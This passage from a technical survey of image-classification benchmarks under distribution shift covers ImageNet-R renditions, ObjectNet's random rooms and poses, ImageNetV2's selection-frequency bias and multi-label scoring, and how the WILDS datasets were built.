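| ResNet-152 | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 |

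Training on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled pictures as the usual training set, hardly helped. Style transfer, which repaints the training photographs in the styles of artworks, helped more. We would expect this if the main problem is an unseen value, since extra photographs include few renditions, while repainted photographs resemble renditions at least in texture. A small gap in the last column doesn't necessarily mean a better network. Adversarial training, which uses pictures with small changes designed to fool the network, produced the smallest gap but the most errors on both sets.

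A ResNeXt-101 pretrained on about a billion Instagram images had an error rate of 24.2% on ImageNet-R, compared with 57.5% without this pretraining. Instagram contains a lot of art, so Hendrycks and colleagues could not tell, without seeing the training images, whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for that network.

The shorter class list is a second change, because it sets $p(y)$ to zero for 800 classes. It also makes the task much easier. ResNet-50 gets 23.9% of ImageNet's full validation set wrong but only 7.9% of the pictures in these 200 classes. Comparing ImageNet-R with the full validation set would therefore hide part of the effect of style, showing an accuracy drop of 40 points instead of 56.

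ImageNet's rule also let some renditions through. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated all 50,000 validation pictures, and one of their marks was for objects that were toys, drawings, sculptures or other depictions. Of the 31,448 pictures that show a single ImageNet class, 410 (1.3%) have this mark and no other. If the training set is similar, it contains well over 10,000 renditions. They are spread unevenly across classes. Every triceratops picture is a rendition, for example, because the animal is extinct.

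ImageNet therefore contains some renditions, though few, and their style correlates somewhat with class. For example, a picture of an animal that looks like plastic is much more likely than the average ImageNet picture to show a triceratops. ImageNet-R also removes this correlation, because all of its images are renditions.

Volkov and colleagues also compared current models on the 410 pictures. EfficientNetV2, a network trained on labelled images, scored 79.0% on them and 88.8% on single-class pictures in general. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75.6% and 77.9%. With 410 pictures the margin of error is a few points, so GPT-5.4's drop could be chance, but EfficientNetV2's is too large. These results don't predict scores on ImageNet-R, because renditions that ImageNet's annotators accepted may look more like photographs than most, and some belong to classes whose training pictures are also renditions.

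### Is a plush lion a lion?

We have so far counted a drawing of a lion as a lion, which is correct if labels record what a picture depicts. If they record what was in front of the camera, a plush lion is a toy, and $p(\text{lion}|x)$ is 0 instead of 1. The shift in ImageNet-R is pure covariate shift only if the training images were labeled by what they depict.

ImageNet's instructions told annotators to reject drawings, but this doesn't settle whether a drawing of a lion should be labelled "lion". Rejected drawings were left out of the data set rather than given another label, so the rule changed $p(x)$ and left $p(y|x)$ undefined for drawings. The renditions that were included despite the rule favour the reading that a label also covers depictions, since ImageNet labels a model of a triceratops "triceratops".

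Volkov and colleagues had to decide the question for their annotators, who kept running into cases like a toy gun, which could be labelled a toy or a gun. They chose to keep the class label and record "rendition" as a separate attribute. This convention is sensible because it lets users score renditions separately, but other datasets can choose differently. ObjectNet, for example, has classes called "stuffed animal", "toy" and "figurine or statue". The same photograph of a plush lion could count as a lion in ImageNet-R and as a stuffed animal in ObjectNet, which would be concept shift between the two benchmarks.

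The correct label is less ambiguous for a painting than for a toy. ImageNet has no competing label for a painted lighthouse, so "lighthouse" is the best answer available even if the object is considered a canvas. A woollen cucumber could also be labelled "wool", which is an ImageNet class, and Volkov and colleagues gave one such picture both labels. The graduate students who checked ImageNet-R were meant to remove cases like this.

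Volkov and colleagues estimated how many ImageNet-R labels are plain mistakes. They took the 22,622 pictures on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, a model trained on pictures with text, gave the same answer. That answer contradicted the benchmark's label in 4.99% of cases. On ImageNet pictures from the same classes, the shared answer contradicted the corrected label in 2.97% of cases. Subtracting the second rate from the first and multiplying by 22,622 gives about 456 wrong labels, or 1.5% of ImageNet-R.

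They call this a lower bound, but that assumes the two models are no more likely to share a mistake about a cartoon than about a photograph. If that assumption is wrong, some of the 456 labels are correct. Either way, an error rate of this size can't explain a gap of 56 points.

### Household objects in random rooms

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, kept to ordinary photographs and changed how the objects appear in them. Pictures on sites like Flickr are ones that people wanted to share, and this favours typical backgrounds and poses. For ObjectNet, workers on Mechanical Turk photographed objects in their own homes, following instructions on their phones:

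1. The worker chose an available object from a list of ten. Rare objects came up more often, to keep the classes at similar sizes.
2. The software picked a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), a viewpoint (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations, all at random.
3. An animated box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, demonstrated the pose. Workers saw almost no pictures of the objects themselves, so that nothing would steer them towards a particular kind of chair.
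4. The worker lined the object up with the box on the phone's screen and took the picture.

The team collected 95,824 pictures from 5,982 workers and threw out about 48% of them. In 23% of the pictures, the worker had photographed a screen instead of a real object. Another 20% came from places where many workers share the same rooms. The checkers had instructions to be permissive and keep pictures of objects that were merely hard to recognize.

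ObjectNet's random assignment should make $p(a|y) = p(a)$ for the room, the viewpoint and the rotation. A kettle in a bedroom is an example of a removed correlation, because ImageNet has both kettles and bedrooms but seldom shows them together. A chair on its back with its legs towards the camera is closer to an unseen attribute value. A single ObjectNet photograph can combine both kinds of shift, so we can't tell from a wrong answer which one caused it.

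Some correlation remains. Barbu and colleagues note that workers hold certain objects more often than others, that some classes tend to have particular colours, and that some objects are hard to turn. Workers could match a rotation only to within about 20 degrees, and they chose where in the room to put the object.

For clear photographs, the new rooms and poses are covariate shift, because a kettle is still a kettle in any room. When an object is too blurry to identify, there is also some concept shift, as with the distant animal on grass, because the room is no longer evidence of the object's class.

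ObjectNet has 313 classes, of which 113 also occur in ImageNet. A network trained on ImageNet can be tested without further training only on the 18,574 pictures in those 113 classes. Barbu and colleagues tested six networks, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), and each was 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on these pictures than on the same classes in ImageNet. ResNet-152 got 29% right. It recognized 60% to 80% of plungers, safety pins and drills, but fewer than 5% of French presses, pitchers and plates.

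The class frequencies also differ from ImageNet's. The shared classes have between 55 and 284 pictures each, while ImageNet's validation set has 50 per class. New frequencies change the average accuracy when some classes are harder than others, but they don't change the accuracy within each class, so they can't be the main reason for a drop this large.

### How much do the room and the rotation matter?

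Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the three controlled attributes. Their main evidence is how ResNet-152's accuracy varies with each one. For each class, they ranked the rooms from best to worst by accuracy, then averaged the ranked values over all classes. They did the same for viewpoints and rotations. The best and worst settings differed by 15 points for rooms, 15 for viewpoints and 20 for rotations. They say that keeping only the better settings brings accuracy most of the way back to its ImageNet level.

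Ranking within each class exaggerates these differences. A shared class has about 164 pictures on average, or 41 per room. If the room made no difference and the network got 29% right everywhere, the accuracy measured in one room would still have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.29 \times 0.71/41}$, or about 7 points. The best and worst of four such values differ by about twice that on average, so chance alone would produce a gap of nearly 15 points between rooms. It would produce a gap of about 10 points between the three viewpoints. These gaps would be smaller for classes where accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, but much of the reported effect of rooms could still be noise.

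A fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence that the pictures themselves are difficult. Barbu and colleagues forbid training on ObjectNet, but they made one exception and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of its pictures. With eight pictures per class, accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39%, and with 64 it reached 50%. On eleven other data sets, eight pictures per class had added about 37 points. If the features in the earlier layers separated the classes well and only the labels or class frequencies had changed, a new last layer should have recovered most of the lost accuracy. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of pose from other difficulties, one of which turned out to be large.

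### Cropping to a single object

ObjectNet's pictures often show a room with several things in it, while ImageNet's often show one object close up. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, argued that the original test had mixed recognizing an object with finding it in a scene. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 pictures and ran six networks on the boxes alone.

With his own code, Borji measured accuracy 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes than on the whole pictures. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%. But his scores on whole pictures were lower than the published ones, perhaps because he prepared the images differently. Accuracy on the boxes was only 10 to 15 points higher than the published scores.

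| Comparison | Points recovered | Points of the drop that remain | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borji's box scores against the published scores | 10–15 | 25–35 | about 60–80% |
| Borji's largest gain, added to the published scores | 30 | at least 15 | about a third |

The ranges in the first row compare the recovered points with a drop of 40 to 45 points, and the second row is Borji's optimistic estimate. He concluded that ObjectNet remains much harder than ImageNet even with the boxes, and he maintained this in his later paper, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021). A revised version of *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which presents a family of larger networks, also reports a solid improvement from Borji's boxes.

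Barbu and colleagues had described their pictures as easy in this respect, with centred objects and many backgrounds that are not particularly cluttered. Borji had no count of the objects to show otherwise. Cropping also enlarges the object, so the gain may come as much from size as from reduced clutter. But when Volkov and colleagues cropped ImageNet pictures to the largest marked object, all eight models they tested became less accurate, by 6 to 11 points. The comparison is rough, because the models are newer and a prediction for an uncropped picture counted as correct if it matched any object in it. Still, it suggests that ObjectNet's framing differs from ImageNet's in a way that lowers networks' accuracy and that nobody planned as part of the controls.

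Clutter can also make the label ambiguous. If a photograph shows a desk lamp, a chair and a printer, the correct answer is whichever object the worker was told to photograph, and the picture may not show which one that was. Some errors are then unavoidable, as with the most heavily damaged pictures in ImageNet-C. ImageNet has the same problem. Volkov and colleagues found that a third of its validation pictures contain objects from several of its classes.

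The top-5 scores in the original paper limit how much this can explain. Top-5 scoring counts a picture as correct if the label is among the network's five best guesses, so a network that recognized everything on the desk would usually get the picture right. Networks lost 40 to 45 points on this score too.

Some labels are doubtful for other reasons. Borji found pictures with wrong labels, containers of pet food that he could identify only by reading the packaging, and classes that are easy to confuse, such as bath towel, full-sized towel and dishrag. The method that found 456 wrong labels in ImageNet-R found 436 in the shared part of ObjectNet, or 2.3%. Even so, seven annotators in a pilot study by Barbu and colleagues reached about 95% accuracy when they named all the objects in a scene, although this is easier than picking out the one labelled object.

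### Recognizing objects in unusual poses

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, isolated the effect of rotation by keeping the background the same. Using computer graphics, they placed 3D models of 17 objects, including a park bench and a fire engine, on two typical backgrounds and a plain grey one, and turned each object in steps around three axes. Because the typical backgrounds still matched the objects, only the pose was new.

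All 38 networks tested were less accurate on rotated objects than on nearly upright ones, by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and by 29.5 on average. Networks trained on very large datasets generally did better, and the best was a version of EfficientNet trained with 300 million extra images. Most networks were slightly less accurate when an object was turned towards or away from the camera than when it was turned within the image plane. Turns of 90 degrees reduced accuracy the most.

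Weak networks did better when the background stayed upright behind a rotated object, but the strongest did better when the background rotated with the object, and better still without any natural background. Abbas and Deny think that familiar background features help weak networks, while a background that doesn't fit the object's orientation hurts strong ones. If so, the effects of an unusual pose and an unusual room can interact, and the accuracy drop on ObjectNet can't be neatly divided between them.

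The same paper tested rotation together with changes in size. For most networks, a simple product gave a good prediction:

$$p(\text{correct, rotated and resized}) \approx p(\text{correct, rotated}) \times p(\text{correct, resized})$$

A network that classifies 80% of images correctly under one change and 70% under another would get about 56% right under both. Moderate weaknesses can so combine into a large drop in accuracy when a photograph differs from the training pictures in several ways.

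Accuracy fell less when Abbas and Deny tested the networks on real images, about 10,000 frames from videos that people had filmed while walking around everyday objects. It was on average only 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2 pictures of the same ten classes, and four networks with very large training sets did almost equally well on both. Someone who walks around a bench never sees it upside down, so the videos contain new viewpoints but few of the rotations in ObjectNet.

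Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested networks and people on the same 51 objects, shown upright and rotated without any background. They offered two possible names for each, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
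| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The test was somewhat unfair to networks, because an EfficientNet had already misclassified nearly half the rotated pictures. On the rest, the five vision networks still averaged only 80%. The language models in the table date from 2024 and are several generations old, but even then Gemini matched people on this test.

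Newer work tests a harder skill, a kind of mental rotation. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) found that many models can read text in a picture both before and after the picture is rotated, but almost never predict from the original what the rotated picture will show. A model can fail this test and still recognize a chair on its back.

People with enough time recognized the rotated objects as reliably as the upright ones, so the labels still hold and the shift is covariate shift, even where networks fail. Some poses, however, hide the features that identify the object. Abbas and Deny give the example of a hammerhead shark turned so that its head is out of sight, which a person would also mistake for another kind of shark.

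## ImageNetV2: repeating the original data collection

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNetV2, an attempt to repeat ImageNet's data collection without changing anything. ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, by contrast, use pictures chosen to differ from ImageNet's. Networks scored about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet's validation set, although an exact repeat should have produced about the same scores.

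### Ten new pictures per class

The team copied the original procedure as far as its documentation allowed:

1. They searched Flickr for the name of each class and its synonyms. ImageNet's validation pictures come almost entirely from Flickr, although its training pictures come from several search engines.
2. They took photographs from the year after ImageNet's final release in July 2012, or from two years where a class had too few. The original period might have run out of good pictures, and it could have supplied near-duplicates of ImageNet's own.
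3. They sorted the results by upload date, because Flickr's ranking by relevance might itself rely on a network trained on ImageNet. This gave 208,145 candidates.
4. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 pictures and ticked those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and every grid also contained some original validation pictures.
5. The team sampled ten pictures per class, then checked them by hand and replaced the bad ones, in 33 rounds.

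A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who accept it as an example of its proposed class. It varies a lot between classes. Workers often confused "nail", the fastener, with fingernails, so even ImageNet's own pictures of nails had low selection frequencies. The team therefore matched the new pictures to the original ones by selection frequency within each class, using five bins. If 40% of a class's original pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that bin.

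The hand check was partly subjective. At one point about half the great white shark images showed museum models or statues, a larger share than in ImageNet, and the team replaced some of them with images of live sharks. But the checks raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by about 4 points, so they can't have caused the drop.

Recht and colleagues also built two other test sets from the same candidates, using different selection rules:

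| Test set | Rule | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same frequencies as ImageNet, by class | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | The ten highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The same workers gave the original images an average selection frequency of 0.71. Changing only the selection rule changes accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the weakest and strongest networks tested from the years after AlexNet. Here, as usual, "ImageNetV2" means the MatchedFrequency set.

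### Have researchers overused the old test set?

By 2019, researchers had been comparing networks on the same 50,000 validation pictures for years. Keeping whatever scores best can favour networks that happen to suit those particular pictures, and their scores are then too high. To separate this from other causes, Recht and colleagues split the increase in error into three parts. Let $e_{old}$ and $e_{new}$ be a network's measured errors on the two test sets, and $\bar e_{old}$ and $\bar e_{new}$ its errors on the distributions behind them:

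$$e_{new} - e_{old} = (\bar e_{old} - e_{old}) + (\bar e_{new} - \bar e_{old}) + (e_{new} - \bar e_{new})$$

The adaptivity gap, $\bar e_{old} - e_{old}$, is the effect of reusing the test set. The distribution gap, $\bar e_{new} - \bar e_{old}$, is the effect of distribution shift. The generalization gap, $e_{new} - \bar e_{new}$, is random variation from sampling the new test set. With 10,000 images, this variation is about ±1 percentage point at 95% confidence, which is far too small to explain the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2.

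One network's scores can't separate the other two gaps, because nobody can measure $\bar e_{old}$ or $\bar e_{new}$ directly. Recht and colleagues therefore compared many networks, whose accuracies fell close to a straight line:

$$acc_{new} = 1.11 \cdot acc_{orig} - 20.2\%$$

A slope above 1 means that networks with higher original scores lost slightly less accuracy on the new test set. If reuse of the old test set were to blame for the drop, later networks should have lost the most, because they came from more tuning on that set.

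A second experiment supports this conclusion. Recht and colleagues repeatedly trained a ResNet-50, each time holding out a different group of 50,000 training images. Its top-5 accuracy was about 92.6% on the held-out images, 92.5% on the validation set and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. If reuse of the validation set had inflated scores on it by much, accuracy should have been lower on the held-out images than on the validation set.

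Recht and colleagues concede that the slope can't reveal a form of reuse that costs every network the same amount. It is also weaker evidence than it looks, as a model from their own paper shows. Suppose the difficulty of pictures follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and a network of skill $s$ gets a picture of difficulty $\tau$ right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its accuracy is then

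$$acc = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

If only the mean difficulty rises, $\Phi^{-1}(acc)$ falls by the same amount for every network. We can check this against the published scores:

| Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop in $\Phi^{-1}(acc)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
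| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |

The last column is nearly constant, so a uniform rise in difficulty would reproduce most of the pattern even if the newer networks were no more robust. The increase from 0.31 to 0.36 could reflect a small effect of reuse, but more varied difficulty among the new pictures would also produce it.

### Matching on a noisy measurement

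The new pictures are harder than the old ones, even though workers seemed to accept both equally often. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that workers would actually accept the new pictures less often. Ten answers give only a rough estimate of a picture's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would accept it. Many Flickr search results are poor examples of their class, so a good score for a Flickr picture is probably a little too high. ImageNet's pictures had already passed one selection, so the same score for one of them is less likely to be an overestimate.

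In their simplified model, the true frequency $s$ follows a Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1. The distribution is $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$ for Flickr and $\text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta)$ for ImageNet. With $\alpha=\beta=2$, the averages are 0.5 and 0.6, respectively. If seven out of ten workers accepted a picture, its expected true frequency is 9/14, or 0.64, for a Flickr picture and 10/15, or 0.67, for an ImageNet picture.

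To turn Flickr's distribution into ImageNet's, each picture should get the weight $2s$, the ratio of the two densities. But the team knows only the number $k$ of workers out of ten who accepted the picture. The ratio of the probabilities of $k$ under the two distributions is $(k+2)/7$. Since $k$ averages $10s$, a picture with true frequency $s$ gets an average weight of

$$\frac{10s+2}{7} = \frac{10}{14}\cdot 2s + \frac{4}{14}\cdot 1$$

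A weight of $2s$ would give ImageNet's distribution, and a weight of 1 leaves Flickr's as it was. The new set therefore has 71% of the intended distribution of selection frequencies and 29% of the raw Flickr one. For $n$ workers, the general formula is

$$p_{new}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{ImageNet}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{Flickr}(s)$$

In the example, the average true frequency of the new set is 0.57 instead of 0.6. Forty workers per picture would raise the intended share to 91%, but no finite number of workers would make the match exact.

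Rechecking the same ten answers can't reveal the error, because they were used to select the pictures. Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected 40 new answers per picture. Workers accepted ImageNet's pictures 85.2% of the time and ImageNetV2's 80.7%, compared with 71% and 73%, respectively, in the original study. Both rates probably rose because the new study paid better and admitted only workers with a good record.

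A change of workers can't explain the whole effect, since it also appears in the original data. Engstrom and colleagues matched the pictures using five of the original answers and kept the rest for checking. The matched set had an average frequency of 0.71 on the five answers used for matching and 0.69 on the rest. Matching with five answers instead of ten also widened the estimated accuracy gap from about 12 points to 14, as expected if noise is the cause.

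They then estimated how accurate networks would be if ImageNetV2 had ImageNet's selection frequencies. Reweighting the pictures by their new scores reduced the average gap from 11.7 ± 1.0 points to 5.7. Scores based on forty answers are still noisy, so this correction is incomplete. The jackknife, a standard statistical method for correcting the remaining bias, reduced the gap to 4.6 points, and a fitted model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5. On the last estimate, selection frequency accounts for 8.1 points, or about 70% of the original gap.

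The correction also lowers the slope of the line to 1.01 ± 0.09. At this slope, newer networks no longer lose less accuracy than older ones, but there is still no clear sign that they lose more. The argument that test-set reuse did not cause the accuracy drop is therefore weaker, but it still holds.

Engstrom and colleagues suggest that further bias may explain the remaining 3.6 points. Their model leaves out the noise added by workers who tick more boxes than others regardless of the picture. ImageNet's pictures were also approved by two groups of workers, those of the original collection and those of the replication, while ImageNetV2's were approved only by the second. Another kind of distribution shift and test-set reuse also remain possible explanations. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, attribute the whole discrepancy to the statistical bias, which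 goes further than the estimate supports.

The two teams' explanations differ less than their numbers. Recht and colleagues had already suspected small variations in the annotation process, and Engstrom and colleagues found a specific one. All four creators of ImageNetV2 also worked on *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues), which tested whether the new pictures are harder for people. The team trained five people to use all 1,000 classes. These people were equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while every network did worse on ImageNetV2. This is compatible with the lower selection frequencies, since a worker skimming a grid may pass over an odd example that a trained person would recognize. But it does mean that the new pictures are harder for networks and hurried workers, not for everyone.

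### Selecting pairs of pictures and labels

The correction explains most of the shift but doesn't remove it, because the pictures in ImageNetV2 still have lower selection frequencies than those in the original set. If we group pictures by true selection frequency, most of the drop in accuracy comes from a subpopulation shift. Both sets contain the same groups, but the groups that networks classify less accurately make up more of ImageNetV2.

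To see which factors of $p(x,y)$ change, note that workers never judge a picture alone. They judge a pair, the picture $x$ and the class $y$ whose search turned it up. Let $q(x,y)$ be the distribution of these pairs among the search results, and $a(x,y)$ the probability that a pair gets into the data set. The data set then has the distribution

$$p(x,y) = \frac{q(x,y)\,a(x,y)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that ImageNet and ImageNetV2 share the same $q$ and differ only in $a$. Both contain equally many pictures of each class, so $p(y)$ stays the same and there is no label shift. Within a class, ImageNetV2 has more pictures with low selection frequencies, so $p(x|y)$ changes, and $p(x)$ with it. The label probability is

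$$p(y|x) = \frac{q(x,y)\,a(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} q(x,y')\,a(x,y')}$$

When a picture clearly shows one thing, workers reject every other class, which leaves only one term in the sum. That makes $p(y|x)$ equal to 1 for the remaining class in both data sets, however strict the selection, so the shift for such pictures is covariate shift.

A photograph of a desk with a monitor and a keyboard can turn up in searches for either object. Suppose it turns up equally often in both, and that the original process kept such a picture 90% of the time as a monitor and 60% of the time as a keyboard. The probability that a kept picture is labelled "monitor" is then 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. If the replication kept it 80% of the time under either label, that probability would be 0.5. This change in label probability for the same picture would be concept shift, even though both labels are true.

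Networks do learn such labelling habits. Beyer and colleagues re-annotated ImageNet's validation set and allowed several labels per picture. More than three-quarters of the pictures labelled "desktop computer", for example, also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Picking one of the valid labels at random would match ImageNet's label about 30% of the time, but two strong networks matched it 71% of the time, so they had evidently learned which of the valid labels ImageNet tends to use. That knowledge would help them less on a replication with different labelling habits. Recht and colleagues copied ImageNet's searches and its instructions to workers, so the habits are probably similar and this part of the shift is probably small.

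### Pictures with several valid labels

Even if no label probability changes, giving each image only one label can distort the comparison between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, because models are marked wrong for other valid answers, as in ObjectNet's cluttered rooms. If ImageNetV2 contains more images with several valid labels, models will score lower on it even if they recognize objects equally well.

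Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that this is a main cause of the drop. By their count, about 48% of ImageNetV2's pictures have several valid labels, compared with about 16% of ImageNet's. They tested 315 networks in three ways:

| Scoring | Gap between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|
| The one original label | 6 to 14 points |
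| Any valid label | 0 to 11 points |
| All valid labels, averaged over groups with equally many labels | 0 to 6 points |

The difference between 16% and 48% is doubtful, however, because the counts come from different annotation projects. The ImageNet labels come from Beyer and colleagues, and the ImageNetV2 labels from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku et al., 2024). Shankar and colleagues had estimated both shares in a single project, using 1,000 pictures from each set, and got 30.0% for ImageNet and 34.4% for ImageNetV2. With samples of that size, a difference of 4.4 points is only about twice its standard error.

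Neither difference seems large enough to explain the 11.7-point drop in accuracy. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), networks were about 10 points less accurate on ImageNet pictures with several objects, and the gap almost vanished when the label of any object in the picture counted as correct. At that rate, an extra 32% of pictures with several labels would lower average accuracy by about 3 points, and an extra 4.4% would lower it by less than half a point.

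The different annotation projects also affect the second row of the table. Accepting more labels per picture makes it easier for a network to be right, and ImageNetV2's annotation project accepts more. The scores in the third row can't have been calculated with the published formula. That formula averages over all 1,000 classes, including those that are correctly left out, so a network that gets a single-label picture wrong would still score 99.8% on it, which rules out gaps as large as the 6 points in the table.

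Anzaku and colleagues conclude that networks do at least as well on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, but their results are more mixed. Among pictures with the same number of labels, networks usually found the full set less often on ImageNetV2, and the researchers acknowledge that a difference remains.

Expert review avoids some of these problems, because the same people can judge both sets. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined the mistakes that a network with 3 billion parameters still made when pictures could have several correct labels. On ImageNet, a panel of five decided that 44% of 676 apparent mistakes were acceptable answers or involved a doubtful label. On ImageNetV2, the figure was 47 out of a sample of 100, not a significant difference. If better labels remove a little under half the errors on each set, they also remove a little under half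 the gap in percentage points, but the ratio between the two error rates stays about the same.

Shankar and colleagues also used several labels per picture when they compared people with networks, and their results give a rough estimate of the remaining drop. On the 590 classes of objects, people were 4 points ahead of the best network on ImageNet and 10 points ahead on ImageNetV2. If people recognized objects equally well in both sets, the network lost about 6 points even with the better labels. This figure can't be combined with the 8.1 points that Engstrom and colleagues attribute to selection frequency, because the two explanations overlap. For example, workers may easily overlook a keyboard in a crowded photograph, and a network may name one of the other objects instead.

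## WILDS: new hospitals, cameras and regions

The shift in ImageNetV2 was unintended, but for WILDS, Koh and colleagues chose data whose source changes, as when a hospital adopts a program developed elsewhere. Each example's domain records the hospital, camera or year it came from.

Four of the six image data sets are classification tasks. In a fifth, PovertyMap, the label is a number instead of a class, which makes it a useful contrast. (The sixth is about drawing boxes around heads of wheat.)

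| Data set | Input | Label | Domain | Number of domains | Category in WILDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Patch of lymph node tissue | Tumour or normal | Hospital | 5 | Domain generalization |
| RxRx1 | Cells under a microscope | One of 1,139 genetic treatments | Batch of experiments | 51 | Domain generalization |
| iWildCam | Photo from an automatic camera | One of 182 classes, mostly animal species | Camera | 323 | Domain generalization |
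| FMoW | Satellite image | One of 62 types of building or land use | Year and region | 16 × 5 | Both |
| PovertyMap | Satellite image | Wealth index | Country, and urban or rural | 23 × 2 | Both |

The last column depends only on whether the test domains occur in training and in what proportions, not on how the domains differ. A new hospital might use a darker dye, which changes $p(x|y)$, treat more advanced cancers, which changes $p(y)$, or employ pathologists who draw tumour boundaries more generously, which changes $p(y|x)$. All three count as domain generalization, so to find the formal shift, we have to look at how each data set was made.

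### Camelyon17 and RxRx1: fixed class frequencies

Camelyon17 contains ten microscope slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into patches and labelled a patch "tumour" if pathologists had marked any tumour in its central square. The training patches come from three hospitals, the validation patches (used to choose a model's settings) from a fourth, and the test patches from the fifth.

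The team discarded surplus normal patches so that half of each hospital's patches show tumour. This rules out label shift, which real hospitals would probably face. The test hospital supplies 2.4 times as many patches as the validation hospital, mainly because its slides contain more tumour.

With class frequencies fixed, the change has to be in $p(x|y)$. Laboratories dye tissue to make its cells visible, and earlier research on similar data found that differences in staining are the main source of variation between hospitals. If a pathologist would give the same answer whatever the dye, this is covariate shift. But some patches are ambiguous. When both classes are equally common, Bayes' theorem gives

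$$p(\text{tumour}|x) = \frac{p(x|\text{tumour})}{p(x|\text{tumour}) + p(x|\text{normal})}$$

Suppose that 3% of tumour patches and 1% of normal patches in the training hospitals are dark and out of focus. A patch like this has a 0.75 probability of showing tumour. If a darker dye raises both shares to 4% in the new hospital, the probability falls to 0.5, which is concept shift. Pathologists at different hospitals may also mark tumours differently, and the way the dataset was built does not rule this out.

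RxRx1 has fixed class frequencies for a different reason. Recursion, a biotechnology company, ran the same experiment 51 times, mostly using short pieces of RNA that suppress particular genes. Each run, or batch, has 1,232 usable wells of cells, with one well for each of 1,108 treatments and four for each of 31 control conditions. Apart from a few failed wells, every batch therefore has the same $p(y)$.

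The batches differ in conditions such as temperature, humidity and chemical concentration, which change how the cells look and can mimic the effects of a treatment. For example, Koh and colleagues note that a more concentrated growth medium can make cells multiply, just as more active growth genes do. The same image can therefore correspond to different treatments in different batches. This kind of concept shift is probably more common here than in Camelyon17 because many treatments have only subtle effects.

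RxRx1 also contains a subpopulation shift, because the batches use four types of human cell. The rarest type makes up 3 of the 33 training batches, 1 of the 4 validation batches and 1 of the 14 test batches. A standard network classified 19.4% of the validation images and 29.9% of the test images correctly, and Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to the mix of cell types.

### iWildCam: backgrounds and species change together

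The photographs in iWildCam come from camera traps, which take a burst of pictures when something moves in front of them. Koh and colleagues randomly assigned 243 cameras to training, 32 to validation and 48 to testing. The cameras differ in background, vegetation, lighting and angle, and also in the animals they record. Irie, Schlag and colleagues found in *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021) that half the cameras recorded fewer than five of the 182 classes, and none recorded more than 24. So $p(x|y)$ and $p(y)$ both change from one camera to the next.

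Random assignment should make class frequencies similar in the training and test sets. But the number of pictures per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494, so a few busy cameras can make the frequencies differ. The validation cameras happened to take fewer empty pictures, which partly explains why a standard network got 62.7% right on them but 71.6% on the test cameras. To keep busy cameras from dominating the result, *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) also reports accuracy averaged over cameras with at least 50 pictures.

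Some concept shift also occurs between cameras, because ecologists label bursts of pictures differently. Some give every picture in a burst the name of the animal that set off the camera, even if it has already left. Others label each picture separately. A picture of empty forest can therefore be labeled "empty" at one camera and "ocelot" at another. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) traces most of the label errors in iWildCam to annotation of whole bursts. The cameras are split at random, so both practices should be about equally common in training and test data. The inconsistency therefore lowers accuracy on both but has little effect on the gap between them.

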